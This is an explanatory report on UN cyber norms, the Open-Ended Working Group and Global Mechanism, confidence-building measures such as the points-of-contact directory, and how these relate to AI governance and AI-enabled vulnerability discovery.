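# Coordinating AI governance with international cyber norms and cyber resilience

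## Cyber diplomacy, cyber resilience and AI governance: the background

Cyber diplomacy is negotiation among governments over how states should use computer networks, including against each other. Cyber resilience is the more technical work of preventing cyber incidents, getting through them and recovering afterwards. AI governance covers the rules, principles and tests that governments and companies apply to artificial intelligence. The three fields developed mostly separately, with different officials and different meetings. They now share a problem, because AI models can find flaws in software, can help people both attack and defend networks, and are themselves targets.

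### Cyber diplomacy

UN diplomats call their subject ICT, short for information and communications technology. Most other people say "cyber", and *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably. The UN talks are meant to stop hostile acts on computer networks from endangering peace between states. Because the talks fall under the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, the participants are mostly diplomats.

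Companies have had a harder time joining the talks. RUSI's *UN Norms*, a think-tank commentary on the talks, recounts that in 2013 a large American technology company organised a dinner for the negotiators. The host asked whether any of them wished to speak, and none did. Attitudes have softened somewhat since then, but states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied for accreditation to the UN's new cyber forum, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an analysis from a European research project on cyber diplomacy.

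The main product of this negotiation is a "framework of responsible state behaviour". Dominioni and Persi Paoli describe five parts: a shared understanding of threats, a set of norms, the affirmation that international law applies to ICT, confidence-building measures, and help for countries that lack cyber expertise. Confidence-building measures are practical steps, such as naming an official whom other governments can call, that make states less likely to misread each other in a crisis.

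The UN's cyber norms are voluntary. A state that breaks a binding rule of international law, whether from treaty or custom, is legally responsible. A state that ignores a norm does not break the law merely by doing so, though other governments can hold the lapse against it. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), where the eleven current norms first appeared, described norms as standards by which the international community can assess what states do and intend. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states repeated that norms neither replace nor alter their binding obligations.

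Several of the eleven norms concern critical infrastructure, meaning the systems a society most depends on, such as power grids, water supply and hospitals. States agreed that each would decide which of its infrastructure is critical, so two governments can disagree about whether an attack hit a critical system.

The negotiations have largely avoided some of the most serious subjects. RUSI says that cybercrime went to a different part of the UN, and that negotiators routinely leave out espionage and have discussed offensive operations only in general terms. In its view, these omissions made agreement possible but also limited its value. That is a harsh judgement on two decades of work, but it explains why the framework offers more on cooperation after an incident than on the hacking that major powers do every day.

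### Cyber resilience

NIST, the US standards agency, defines *cyber resiliency* in its glossary as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to trouble. Incident responders, software makers, security researchers and network operators do this work. Many countries have a national computer emergency response team (CERT), which takes reports of incidents, helps victims and shares warnings with its counterparts abroad. The work succeeds when a warning reaches the right operators, or when they install a fix before an attacker arrives.

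Most cybersecurity vocabulary builds on the term "vulnerability", which NIST defines, in one of several versions, as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger to harmful effect. An exploit is the code or technique used to take advantage of a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and writing a working exploit are separate skills, and many known vulnerabilities never get an exploit. Saying that an AI model can find vulnerabilities is therefore different from saying that it can break into systems.

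A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so the maker has had zero days to fix it. NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers any attack through a previously unknown flaw in hardware or software. Even after a fix comes out, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack everyone who has not installed it.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files or systems until the victim pays. Attackers often also threaten to publish stolen data. In their 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, states expressed particular concern that attackers can now buy ransomware as a service. Buyers need much less skill than the people who wrote the software.

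Regulators have also had trouble with the field's terms. When the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation across countries, revised its cyber vocabulary, it received mixed views on whether "cyber incident" should cover accidents or only malicious acts. The choice matters for AI governance because an AI system could enter someone else's network without any person intending harm, and under the narrower definition that might not count as a cyber incident.

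### AI governance

AI governance is the youngest and broadest of the three fields. It covers bias, jobs, children, human rights, the spread of computing power to poorer countries and the risk that an advanced system could cause a catastrophe. Government AI officials and researchers take part, and companies have a larger role than in cyber diplomacy because they build the models and hold most of the information about them. The field produces principles, declarations, scientific assessments and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold).

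People want AI governance to cover a wide range of issues. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. Cyber security therefore has to share attention with other issues in an AI forum, whereas it is the whole agenda at the First Committee's ICT talks.

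Much of the security debate concerns frontier models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), signed by 28 countries and the European Union, defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because the definition changes as the technology advances, a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now. The signatories named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and said developers have a strong responsibility for safety testing. Like the UN norms, the declaration is voluntary.

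A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, where the developer can't monitor it, which makes them an obvious target for theft. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. In cyber work, an agent might scan a system, try an exploit, read the error message and try again. One agent placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert assessment of AI risks.

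### How the fields reached 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1998 | The UN General Assembly adopts Russia's resolution on information security |
| 2004 | The first Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on ICT security begins |
| 2015 | The fourth GGE agrees eleven voluntary norms |
| November 2023 | The first AI safety summit meets at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | The last Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) on ICT security finishes its work |
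| 6–7 July 2026 | The Global Dialogue on AI Governance holds its first session, in Geneva |
| 20–24 July 2026 | The Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent ICT security forum, holds its first substantive session, in New York |

The cyber talks began modestly. In *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on the subject in general, the definition of its basic notions, and whether international principles would be advisable. RUSI describes Russia's 1998 proposal as a bid for a binding agreement, but the text the Assembly adopted does not propose one.

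A group of experts first met to discuss the answers six years later. This first GGE had 15 members, who could not agree on, among other things, whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. They produced no agreed report, according to *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). RUSI blames American opposition. The 2013 group agreed that international law applies to cyberspace, and the 2015 group, with experts from 20 countries including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on the norms.

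The process then broke down when the 2016–17 group failed. Gavrilovic, Grottola and colleagues (2025), in *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations at the United Nations*, attribute the failure chiefly to a dispute over how a state may respond to a cyberattack, including whether it may claim self-defence. In 2018 the General Assembly adopted two rival resolutions, one sponsored by the United States for another small expert group and one sponsored by Russia for an OEWG that any member state could join. Both groups reached agreement in 2021, somewhat unexpectedly, and a second OEWG continued alone until July 2025. Its members agreed by consensus to replace the temporary groups with the Global Mechanism. RUSI still regards the 2015 norms as the high point of the effort.

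AI governance moved much faster than the cyber talks, which took 15 years to get from a closed group of 15 experts to a forum open to every state. It went from a summit of 28 countries to a UN-wide dialogue in less than three years. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls the Geneva meeting the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states. All of them could take part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. The lower stakes probably explain part of the speed. Governments went to Geneva to exchange views, and the meeting ended in a summary by its co-chairs, which no state had to accept line by line.

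The two UN tracks also have formally different scopes. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up the Global Dialogue, confines it to the non-military domain. The cyber talks sit in a disarmament committee and deal with military uses of ICT among other threats. According to EU Cyber Direct, the cyber negotiators had no mandate to address AI during the OEWG years, but they discussed it anyway. In their 2025 report, they noted that AI models had lowered the barriers to malicious activity and called for the protection of AI systems and their training data. The Global Mechanism's first chair is now also one of the Global Dialogue's two co-chairs.

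How much the fields need to work together depends on how AI changes cyber risk, and expert opinion on this has shifted. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), which drew on workshops with security companies, officials and researchers, concluded that AI would make attacks faster and more frequent and let more people attempt them, but would leave the nature of the risk largely unchanged in the short term. If that is right, the existing cyber bodies mainly need to work faster and with more staff. After the July 2026 session of the Global Mechanism, EU Cyber Direct went further, arguing that AI brings forms of autonomy that strain norms written for conduct under human direction. If so, cyber officials also need to know how AI systems behave. They lack this knowledge, but AI bodies are beginning to collect it.

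### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company is testing an AI model before release. The model finds a serious flaw in software that runs on hospital and power-company servers in dozens of countries, and writes a working exploit. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the flaw yet.

Responding is clearly part of the job of CERTs and cyber diplomats. The company, or its national CERT, should tell the software's maintainers privately so that they can write a fix, and CERTs in other countries should then warn the operators. If one government suspects that another is already using the flaw, diplomats may have to talk before anyone retaliates.

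Officials who oversee AI also have a claim, but they will ask different questions: whether other models can do the same, whether the company should go ahead with the release, and how well it protects the weights. A CERT has no particular competence to answer these questions, and an annual two-day meeting on AI cannot get a fix onto a hospital's servers within days.

AI officials and incident responders come into conflict over information they both need. An AI official may want to see the exploit to judge how capable the model is. An incident responder wants as few people as possible to see it until the fix is out, because every extra copy could leak. Without an agreed procedure, the company might receive two requests for the same report in different formats, or none if each side assumes the other is handling it. The burden would fall hardest on small countries, where the same few officials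 may have to cover both subjects.

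## The eleven UN norms for state behaviour in cyberspace

The UN's eleven norms give governments some agreed expectations for dealing with the hypothetical flaw described above. States should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and should help a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack. No one can force a state to do either, and governments have argued for a decade about how useful the norms are without enforcement.

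### What states agreed to

The 2015 expert group lettered its norms a to k. *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak, 2026), a study of how the European Union carries out the norms, classes eight as positive commitments and three (c, f and k) as prohibitions.

| Norm | In plain words, states should... | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| a | work together to make ICT more secure and stable, and to prevent practices they recognise as harmful | Act |
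| b | weigh all the relevant information about an incident, including its context, its effects and how hard it is to identify the attacker | Act |
| d | consider how best to cooperate against criminals and terrorists who use ICT | Act |
| e | respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression | Act |
| g | protect their own critical infrastructure | Act |
| h | respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks on it from their own territory | Act |
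| i | take reasonable steps to keep ICT supply chains trustworthy, and try to stop malicious tools and hidden functions from spreading | Act |
| j | encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about fixes | Act |
| c | not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts using ICT | Refrain |
| f | not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that breaches their legal obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or hinders it in serving the public | Refrain |
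| k | not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad | Refrain |

The table's division is not strict. Norm c is worded as a restraint, but a government can often keep it only by acting, because someone has to notice the attack and shut it down. In a 2024 declaration that Pawlak quotes, EU member states accepted that they must take feasible measures once they "know or ought to have known" that someone is using infrastructure on their territory against another state's rights. They added that they need not monitor every network in advance. The EU regards this duty, known as due diligence, as binding law, whereas the norm is voluntary.

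Norm f applies only to activity that already breaches a state's legal obligations, and the experts explained in their 2015 report to the UN General Assembly that norms do not seek to prohibit anything international law otherwise allows. The norm therefore forbids hardly any act that was lawful before. Its main use is to signal that other governments will take attacks on critical infrastructure especially seriously.

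States could also argue over whether norm f covers pre-positioning, which means breaking into a system such as a power grid and leaving malware or a way back in for later use. The wording leaves this open because dormant malware has not yet damaged or impaired anything. RUSI's 2026 commentary suggests a new norm against pre-positioning in peacetime, and that norm would be largely redundant if norm f plainly covered the practice.

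The General Assembly welcomed the experts' report without a vote and called on all member states to be guided by it. In 2021 another expert group added guidance on what each norm involves. In *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Kastelic (2026) found no state on record as explicitly opposing the norms during the 2021–2025 OEWG, though several questioned whether the norms were legitimate or effective.

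### How the norms fit with the other four pillars

The norms depend on the other four parts of the UN framework, which diplomats call pillars: threats, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building.

Under the threats pillar, states record the dangers they agree on. In 2022 a ransomware attack crippled government ministries in Costa Rica, and the country declared a national emergency. The following year, states added ransomware to their OEWG report. RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a collection of expert assessments, treats the addition as recognition that ransomware is a matter of international peace and security. A government that wants to invoke norm c against a country sheltering ransomware gangs can now cite that agreement.

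International law is the binding pillar. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, list the principles that the 2015 experts considered central:

- sovereign equality
- the peaceful settlement of disputes
- the ban on the threat or use of force
- respect for human rights
- non-intervention in other states' internal affairs

A cyber operation that violates a binding obligation under one of these principles is unlawful whether or not it also breaks a norm.

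Diplomats do not always separate law from norms. The 2012–13 expert group discussed both under a single agenda item. Its successor gave law its own item but kept the word "rules" in the title of the norms item, and Kastelic attributes much of the later confusion to that word. States still propose binding rules in the discussion of voluntary norms. Kastelic suggests that the Global Mechanism move all talk of binding rules to the discussion of law.

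Confidence-building provides the practical channels for applying the norms. Norm h is of little use to a victim who doesn't know whom to call or what to tell them. In their 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, states said that common templates for requesting and offering help could speed up responses and ensure that the country receiving a request has complete information.

Capacity-building matters because many governments cannot yet do what the norms describe. The 2015 experts conceded this, especially for developing countries. Under norm c, for example, a country that cannot detect attacks passing through its servers does not "knowingly" allow them, so it can comply with the norm's wording while victims abroad get no protection.

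### How a voluntary norm can affect conduct

The norms are voluntary, so they can affect conduct only indirectly, most durably through domestic law and the routines of public agencies. For example, a company covered by the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, is legally required to report significant incidents even if its managers don't know about norm b.

Pawlak distinguishes three ways in which a norm and a state's practice come to match:

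- **Alignment:** a state that helped to write the norms projects its existing domestic practice onto the international level.
- **Adoption:** a state takes an agreed norm into its own laws or institutions with little change.
- **Adaptation:** a state reshapes the norm to suit its own legal system, politics and institutions.

In adoption and adaptation, a state acts because of the norm. In alignment, the practice came before the norm, so even a perfect match is no evidence that the norm changed that state's behaviour. For example, norm d cannot have caused the EU's laws against cybercrime, whose origins go back to the early 1990s, though it may have given other countries a reason to copy them.

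Governments can also cite the norms when they say who was responsible for an attack. France referred to violations of the norms in its first public attribution, according to RUSI's ten-year review, and Czechia has done the same. Citing the norms helps the accuser because the other state has endorsed the same text, and because the accuser can object to irresponsible conduct without first showing that it was illegal.

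The EU's Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox, which member states adopted in 2017 and whose guidelines they revised in 2023, sets out nine steps for reaching a common position on a malicious cyber operation. Each member state decides for itself whom to blame, and the EU can attribute an attack only if all of them agree. Under the guidelines, member states considering whether to go public weigh the likely effect on the attacker, the risk of escalation, and whether the statement would promote respect for the voluntary norms. The EU holds that it has no legal duty to reveal its evidence. Withholding evidence protects intelligence sources but makes an attribution easier for the accused to dismiss.

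The last route is to impose political consequences. The toolbox includes private diplomatic protests, public statements and sanctions, and the EU has used it to support Georgia, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Australia. Many of the resulting statements cite the UN framework. How much this hurts the offender depends on who joins in and whether the offender cares about their opinion.

### What the EU has put into practice

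Pawlak's study, which the think tank Interface published in July 2026, is a detailed attempt to link the norms to everyday government. Pawlak used the text of each norm to draw up questions about what carrying it out would involve, then searched EU laws, published policies, institutions and partnerships for measures that served the same aims. Pawlak excluded measures still under negotiation and the national measures of the 27 member states. A measure could qualify even if it did not mention the UN norms or result from them.

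The search found 55 internal measures, including some for every norm. For norm h, the EU has set up a Cybersecurity Reserve of vetted private companies that can help member states respond to major incidents, and has opened it to Moldova and Ukraine. For norm i, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to list at least the main software components in their products. For norm j, each member state must name a response team to act as a trusted intermediary between people who find flaws and the companies that need to fix them.

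Pawlak considers the EU's work most robust where legislation defines duties, names a supervisor and provides for enforcement. The protection of critical infrastructure is among the strongest areas. NIS2 requires organisations in 18 sectors to manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents. Pawlak recommends that other regions also start with infrastructure, because governments find it easier to act when the aim is concrete, such as keeping a hospital open.

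The study's main finding is that the EU has put positive commitments into practice more readily than prohibitions, and its annex is consistent with this. The annex has 63 entries, presumably more than 55 because some measures appear under several norms. Among the positive commitments, norm i, on supply chains, has nine entries, and norms b and j have seven each. Among the prohibitions, norm f has four entries and norm k has three. Norm c, also a prohibition, has six, but most of those measures also appear under other norms.

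Even the few entries for norms f and k are mostly indirect. One measure for norm f is the EU's designation of critical sectors. Pawlak suggests that this list could help an operator in a European cyber command recognise what is off limits abroad. That is plausible, but the list does not forbid the operator to do anything. For norm k, Pawlak found no EU-wide legal rule against attacking another country's response teams. The EU has instead limited what its own teams may do and published a list of them, so that outsiders know which teams the norm protects.

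This gap does not show that European states break the prohibitions. The EU has little authority over national security, so it could hardly have legislated to restrain its members' armed forces and intelligence agencies. Restraint is also harder to document than a new reporting law, because a decision not to attack a power station usually stays secret.

The larger limit is that Pawlak maps measures without testing whether they changed anyone's conduct. Pawlak says the study is not a definitive assessment of compliance. It does not compare attacks before and after 2015, or the EU with a region that did less.

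EU institutions rarely mention the UN norms when they adopt these measures. Pawlak suggests this could be because the norms had a limited effect, or because officials have absorbed them so deeply that they no longer need to cite them. The evidence fits the first explanation at least as well as the second. The EU had its own reasons to protect its hospitals, banks and single market, and would probably have passed much of this legislation without the norms. To show that officials had absorbed the norms, a researcher would need to find decisions they made differently because of one.

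### Checklists

Few governments have published even a partial account of how they carry out the norms. Pawlak names Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom among those that have linked domestic measures to particular norms, though Russia worked from a different list. UNIDIR runs a survey that lets governments assess their own progress, but only Czechia has made its answers public.

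Regional organisations have been more active. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a checklist in February 2025, accompanied by training and other support. The African Union is working on guidelines. Pawlak finds that the ASEAN checklist, the UN guidance and the EU's measures share many foundations, including national response teams, a coordinating agency, rules for critical infrastructure and cooperation against cybercrime. Governments would want these even without the norms, which may be why the regions agree on them.

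The effort to agree a global checklist stalled. In 2023 the OEWG's members asked their chair to draft one, and they annexed the draft to their 2024 report. A year later they could not agree to adopt it and passed it to the Global Mechanism "with a view to its finalization". RUSI's ten-year review says the checklist had wide support but was not adopted because of a compromise over how much the final report should say about new norms.

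RUSI's 2026 commentary describes the checklist as a baseline of minimal requirements, such as acknowledging receipt of a message. States could not agree even on these because they had tied the checklist to a bigger argument about whether the world needs new cyber rules. ASEAN could write its own checklist without resolving that argument first.

### Breaches and consequences

Devanny (2025), a war studies lecturer at King's College London, makes a fairly strong case for scepticism in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* Devanny considers most of the norms obvious statements of prudent behaviour, and argues that states appear to flout the three prohibitions so routinely that confidence in the whole process suffers. Cybercrime has become a bigger menace since governments agreed to norm c, and pre-positioning in critical infrastructure appears to have worsened since they agreed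 to norm f.

Governments have made such accusations at the UN. In February 2025 the United States told the OEWG that China had pre-positioned itself in critical infrastructure networks in America and around the world to deter American action and cause panic. In response, China's representative asked the United States to assure the world that it had never done the same. Both governments treated pre-positioning as shameful, which is a small point in favour of the norms, but there is no sign that the exchange stopped any pre-positioning.

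Some serious intrusions are harder to classify. According to RUSI's ten-year review, in mid-2025, around the time the OEWG finished, Microsoft blamed Chinese hackers, some of them linked to the state, for using a zero-day vulnerability to break into servers running its SharePoint software. The hackers reportedly got into hundreds of organisations, including the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. If they only wanted information, this was espionage, which none of the eleven norms directly addresses. Counting every large hack as a breach would therefore overstate how often states break the norms, though it would also show how much hostile activity the norms do not cover.

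The consequences have been modest. In 2022 the EU publicly attributed cyber operations against Ukraine to Russia, and in 2024 it issued a statement about Russia's "continued malicious behaviour in cyberspace". Devanny argues that public attribution does not seem particularly effective at curbing the states named, and that Russia has suffered little reputational damage worldwide for harbouring cybercriminals.

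Part of the explanation may be that the diplomats who negotiate norms do not command the agencies that carry out cyber operations. Devanny suggests that the norms represent what diplomats say is acceptable, which may differ from what their military and intelligence colleagues believe or do. Pawlak's results are consistent with this, since the measures in that study come mostly from civilian regulators and response teams.

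In 2015 the United States and China promised, outside the UN framework, not to steal trade secrets through hacking to benefit their own companies, and the G20 endorsed the idea. According to RUSI's 2026 commentary, the deal collapsed within months, as Chinese organisations resumed commercial espionage and the United States did not object. The two governments had never agreed on what the promise covered. China argued that acquiring purely commercial technology to build its industrial base was a matter of national security.

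Defenders of the norms reply that the critics are using the wrong measure. RUSI's ten-year review argues that UN diplomacy works by building up agreed language, which states then use to describe and challenge one another's behaviour, and cites the French and Czech attributions as examples. According to the review, the risk of escalation is likely to grow without shared understandings, however limited. Even Devanny cites older work by the scholar Martha Finnemore, who wrote that a normative approach is more like managing a chronic problem than curing an illness.

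This reply is sound, but it does not establish that the norms change behaviour. The attributions show that governments find the norms useful when they accuse someone, which is no evidence that the accused behaved any better. The sceptics, however, can count only the attacks that happened, because nobody has a record of all the operations that officials considered and dropped because of how they would look. There is very little public evidence that the norms have restrained a capable state from an operation it wanted to carry out. There is better evidence that they help willing governments organise their defences and use the same terms when they complain.

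### Binding rules or existing commitments first

Russia, Iran, Cuba and several other states see this poor record as a reason to negotiate binding rules. Russia proposed a UN Convention on International Information Security, and Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela co-sponsored the version it circulated in December 2024. The convention's supporters say that voluntary norms cannot maintain peace and have not kept up with the technology. Russia has added that the voluntary approach benefits only states with advanced cyber capabilities, because they would lose the most if rules became binding.

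Cuba and Iran also object to how the norms came about. A closed group of 20 experts wrote them, and most countries had no seat in it. Adding new norms now would let the excluded countries help shape the framework. Defenders of the norms usually reply that the whole General Assembly welcomed the experts' report and later told states to be guided by it. This reply addresses the legal objection better than the political one, because most states approved the text without helping to write it.

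The United States, Canada, Germany, Estonia and Poland are among the states that strongly oppose a new treaty. They argue that the problem is noncompliance with existing commitments, which governments should carry out before negotiating new ones. Most states that spoke about norms in the OEWG during 2023 considered the existing ones sufficient. Russia, Iran and Cuba complain that this camp has "overemphasized" implementation.

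Each side also has interests it does not state openly. RUSI's 2026 commentary says that Russia originally aimed to hold back the United States in a military technology where Russia lagged far behind, and wanted to use an agreement to constrain speech. It adds that some Western governments were content with vague UN language about war because it preserved their freedom of action, and argues that no major power is willing to give up offensive cyber operations. Pawlak acknowledges that documenting implementation helps the camp opposed to Russia by countering the claim that the current framework has little practical relevance.

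A treaty might not change much on its own. The UN Charter already prohibits states from using force by any means, including cyber means. A treaty could make a real change by turning voluntary expectations such as norm h into legal duties. However, it would not establish who was behind an attack, and RUSI regards international inspection of cyber activity as technically difficult and politically unacceptable.

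A voluntary agreement can work. RUSI points to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement under which major states restrict missile exports. Its members have seldom broken it, because they share a view of the danger and pool intelligence about who is doing what. The commercial espionage pledge had neither advantage. The comparison suggests that shared aims and good information matter more than whether an agreement is legally binding, and the leading cyber powers have little of either.

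States have agreed to binding rules that target criminals rather than states themselves. The UN now has a convention against cybercrime, which the EU signed in October 2025. Devanny recalls that the security scholar Dorothy Denning predicted in 2001 that countries would find it easier to agree on fighting cybercrime than on limiting their own conduct.

South Africa, Egypt, Brazil and Singapore told the OEWG that states could carry out the existing norms while developing new ones. China said the same about norms, although on international law it has sided with those who want binding rules. All the OEWG's members accepted this position on norms in 2022 and again in their final report, where they described the two tasks as "not mutually exclusive".

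The formula let states finish the report without settling the dispute. Delegations made more than 800 statements on rules, norms and principles over the OEWG's eleven sessions, and Kastelic concludes from the closing statements that states mostly kept to their positions. They had also discussed new norms on subjects such as election interference and AI but agreed on none. The same disagreement resurfaced at the Global Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026, where states did not agree on an agenda for its plenary meetings.

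## The UN Global Mechanism and confidence-building between states

States now argue over a cyber treaty in a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly set it up through resolution 80/16, which endorsed the OEWG's final report and the rules that states had negotiated for the OEWG's successor. The Mechanism is a subsidiary body of the General Assembly and reports to the First Committee, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* (2026). States use it to negotiate, and it doesn't investigate cyber incidents or punish anyone for them.

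Mráz and Filipová (2026), in *Regular Institutional Dialogue*, trace how states arrived at this design. France and its partners wanted a permanent "Programme of Action" to carry out the existing framework, while Russia, Iran and others preferred another OEWG with an end date. The General Assembly adopted a resolution for each side by vote, so two forums might have run in parallel. States had tried that between 2019 and 2021, and it was hardest on small countries with few diplomats. In July 2025 they agreed on one permanent forum but did not settle whether it should write new rules.

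### How the Mechanism works

The Mechanism runs in five-year cycles. States hold a plenary and separate meetings of two Dedicated Thematic Groups in each of the first four years, and a review conference in the fifth. The first review conference is in 2030. EU Cyber Direct points out that the review can change how the Mechanism works but does not decide whether it continues. The thematic groups are less secure because the review conference will decide how many to convene afterwards and what they should cover, according to the UN transcript of the March 2026 organisational session.

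| Part | Task | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary | Discusses all five pillars of the framework and takes formal decisions | A chair who serves two years; for 2026–27, Egriselda López of El Salvador |
| Thematic group 1 | Works on specific challenges in ICT security | Australia and Egypt |
| Thematic group 2 | Works on speeding up capacity-building | Malaysia and the Netherlands |

Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block one. The OEWG worked under the same rule, but it had a deadline. EU Cyber Direct argues that the pressure of an expiring session produced the OEWG's agreed texts, and that a permanent body will need another source of urgency. However, on 20 July 2026 states adopted the agenda they had failed to agree on in March, and it also covers the 2027 plenary.

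The choice of co-facilitators, who lead the thematic groups, was more contentious. López selected them herself. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that its staff prepared with AI tools and then checked, lists Nicaragua and Venezuela among the states that wanted all members to elect or approve them. China's delegate said that nobody had appointed facilitators without consensus since the cyber talks began in 1998, according to the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the July debates. Germany considered it the chair's right to appoint them.

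China applied the same reasoning to the first group's topics. States had never agreed on exactly what this group should cover, and China rightly argued that if the chair picked the subjects with the most support, consensus would turn into a kind of voting. China proposed that states either agree on the topics or let each country raise whatever it considers important. Kiribati, a Pacific state with a tiny diplomatic service, told the same meeting that delegations like its own cannot follow an endless list of subtopics. An open agenda would protect every state's right to speak, but large delegations would make the most use of it.

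### How a confidence-building measure works

States have agreed on eight global confidence-building measures. They include sharing national views on how international law applies, exchanging experience in protecting critical infrastructure, and working with private companies. The most developed is the Points of Contact Directory, a list of officials governments can contact about a cyber incident.

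Suppose that hospitals in one country lose access to their patient records, and investigators trace the attack to servers in another. The second government may have ordered the attack, may be tolerating the criminals behind it, or may know nothing about it. The directory is meant to help as follows:

1. Before any incident, each government names a diplomatic contact and a technical one. Germany, for example, lists its foreign ministry and its cybersecurity agency.
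2. The victim's government finds its counterpart in the directory and sends a message. It can describe the incident, ask what the other side knows, and request technical information or help in stopping the attack.
3. The recipient confirms that the message has arrived and passes it to whichever agency can act on it.
4. The victim's government takes the answer into account before it accuses anyone or retaliates.

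In the UN transcript of the 23 July debate, Côte d'Ivoire justified contact between governments on the grounds that doubt about an incident's origin, intention or scale can turn a technical problem into a political crisis. Contact through the directory is most useful when the government being asked is innocent and willing to help. A guilty government can lie or say nothing, and the directory gives the victim no way to check the answer.

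States have not agreed on what a message should contain. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, has drafted a template. Thailand wants it to include how urgent and confidential a request is. Russia considers the draft a reasonable basis for messages between diplomats but says that technical contacts need precise technical data. Côte d'Ivoire warned against any procedure that would slow an exchange in an emergency. A CERT can do little with a complaint that lacks technical details, but a government under attack may not have them yet.

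### How well the directory works

UNODA invited governments to name their contacts in January 2024, and 92 had done so by 9 May, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The UN's disarmament chief said the total had passed 115 by July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025). A year later, Russia gave the total as 125. Growth has slowed sharply, and about a third of the UN's 193 members have still not named a contact.

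UNODA runs exercises for the contacts and checks them with "ping" tests. UNIDIR (2023), in a study of earlier directories, describes a ping as a test message that measures how long a contact takes to respond. A ping can reveal an outdated address or an unstaffed office, but not whether the official who answers has the authority to help or would do so in a real dispute. Argentina similarly said in July that the directory's success would depend on whether states had the confidence to use it.

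Russia, which takes credit for proposing the directory, complained of "dead contacts", saying that some governments have listed people or organisations with no authority to cooperate and no one available around the clock. It wants UNODA to tell states the results of the ping tests. The Dominican Republic, which rarely sides with Russia in these debates, also wants response figures shared, because they would show how committed each government is. Sharing them would take little effort and would probably be effective, since few foreign ministries would want to be listed as never answering.

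There is less agreement on what counts as proper use. Russia said that certain capitals ignore its requests for political reasons, and that the same countries accuse others of cyberattacks without proof. Germany said its cybersecurity agency had answered messages from "a certain state", which Germany did not name, and had recommended involving a second authority, but that the state kept sending identical requests. Germany called this irresponsible and insincere. Outsiders cannot tell how far either complaint is justified without seeing the messages, but the complaints together show a weakness in any voluntary channel. A government can send requests mainly to put on record that it asked, and the recipient can dismiss a real request as a stunt.

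Australia asked states to keep their requests proportionate and to consider the limited staff of smaller countries. Vanuatu said the same few officials must handle the UN directory, a separate round-the-clock network under the UN cybercrime convention, regional arrangements and direct contact between CERTs. It asked for clear guidance on what each channel is for.

The directory also does not replace the working relationships that get help to a victim. The Dominican Republic recalled a regional ransomware crisis in which direct technical cooperation between countries was key. It called confidence-building measures tools of preventive diplomacy, which do not necessarily work as a real-time response. Tonga said that established relationships with partners brought rapid assistance after an attack on its health system in 2025. It later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those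 responsible. Neither country credited the UN directory. The directory may be most useful between governments that have no such relationship, and the Netherlands described its added value in much the same way.

States also disagree about what qualifies as a confidence-building measure. Iran wants to add one that would make it easier for every country to obtain security products and tools. Germany replied in general terms that confidence-building measures should be voluntary and should not create expectations, let alone obligations. Cuba supports the measures as a useful tool while there is no binding agreement, but it would prefer to have one.

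### The July 2026 plenary

At the first substantive plenary, delegations made 324 statements and discussed the five pillars in turn. Positions on a treaty had not changed. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian information-security association, reports that Russia particularly emphasized legally binding agreements and improving the directory.

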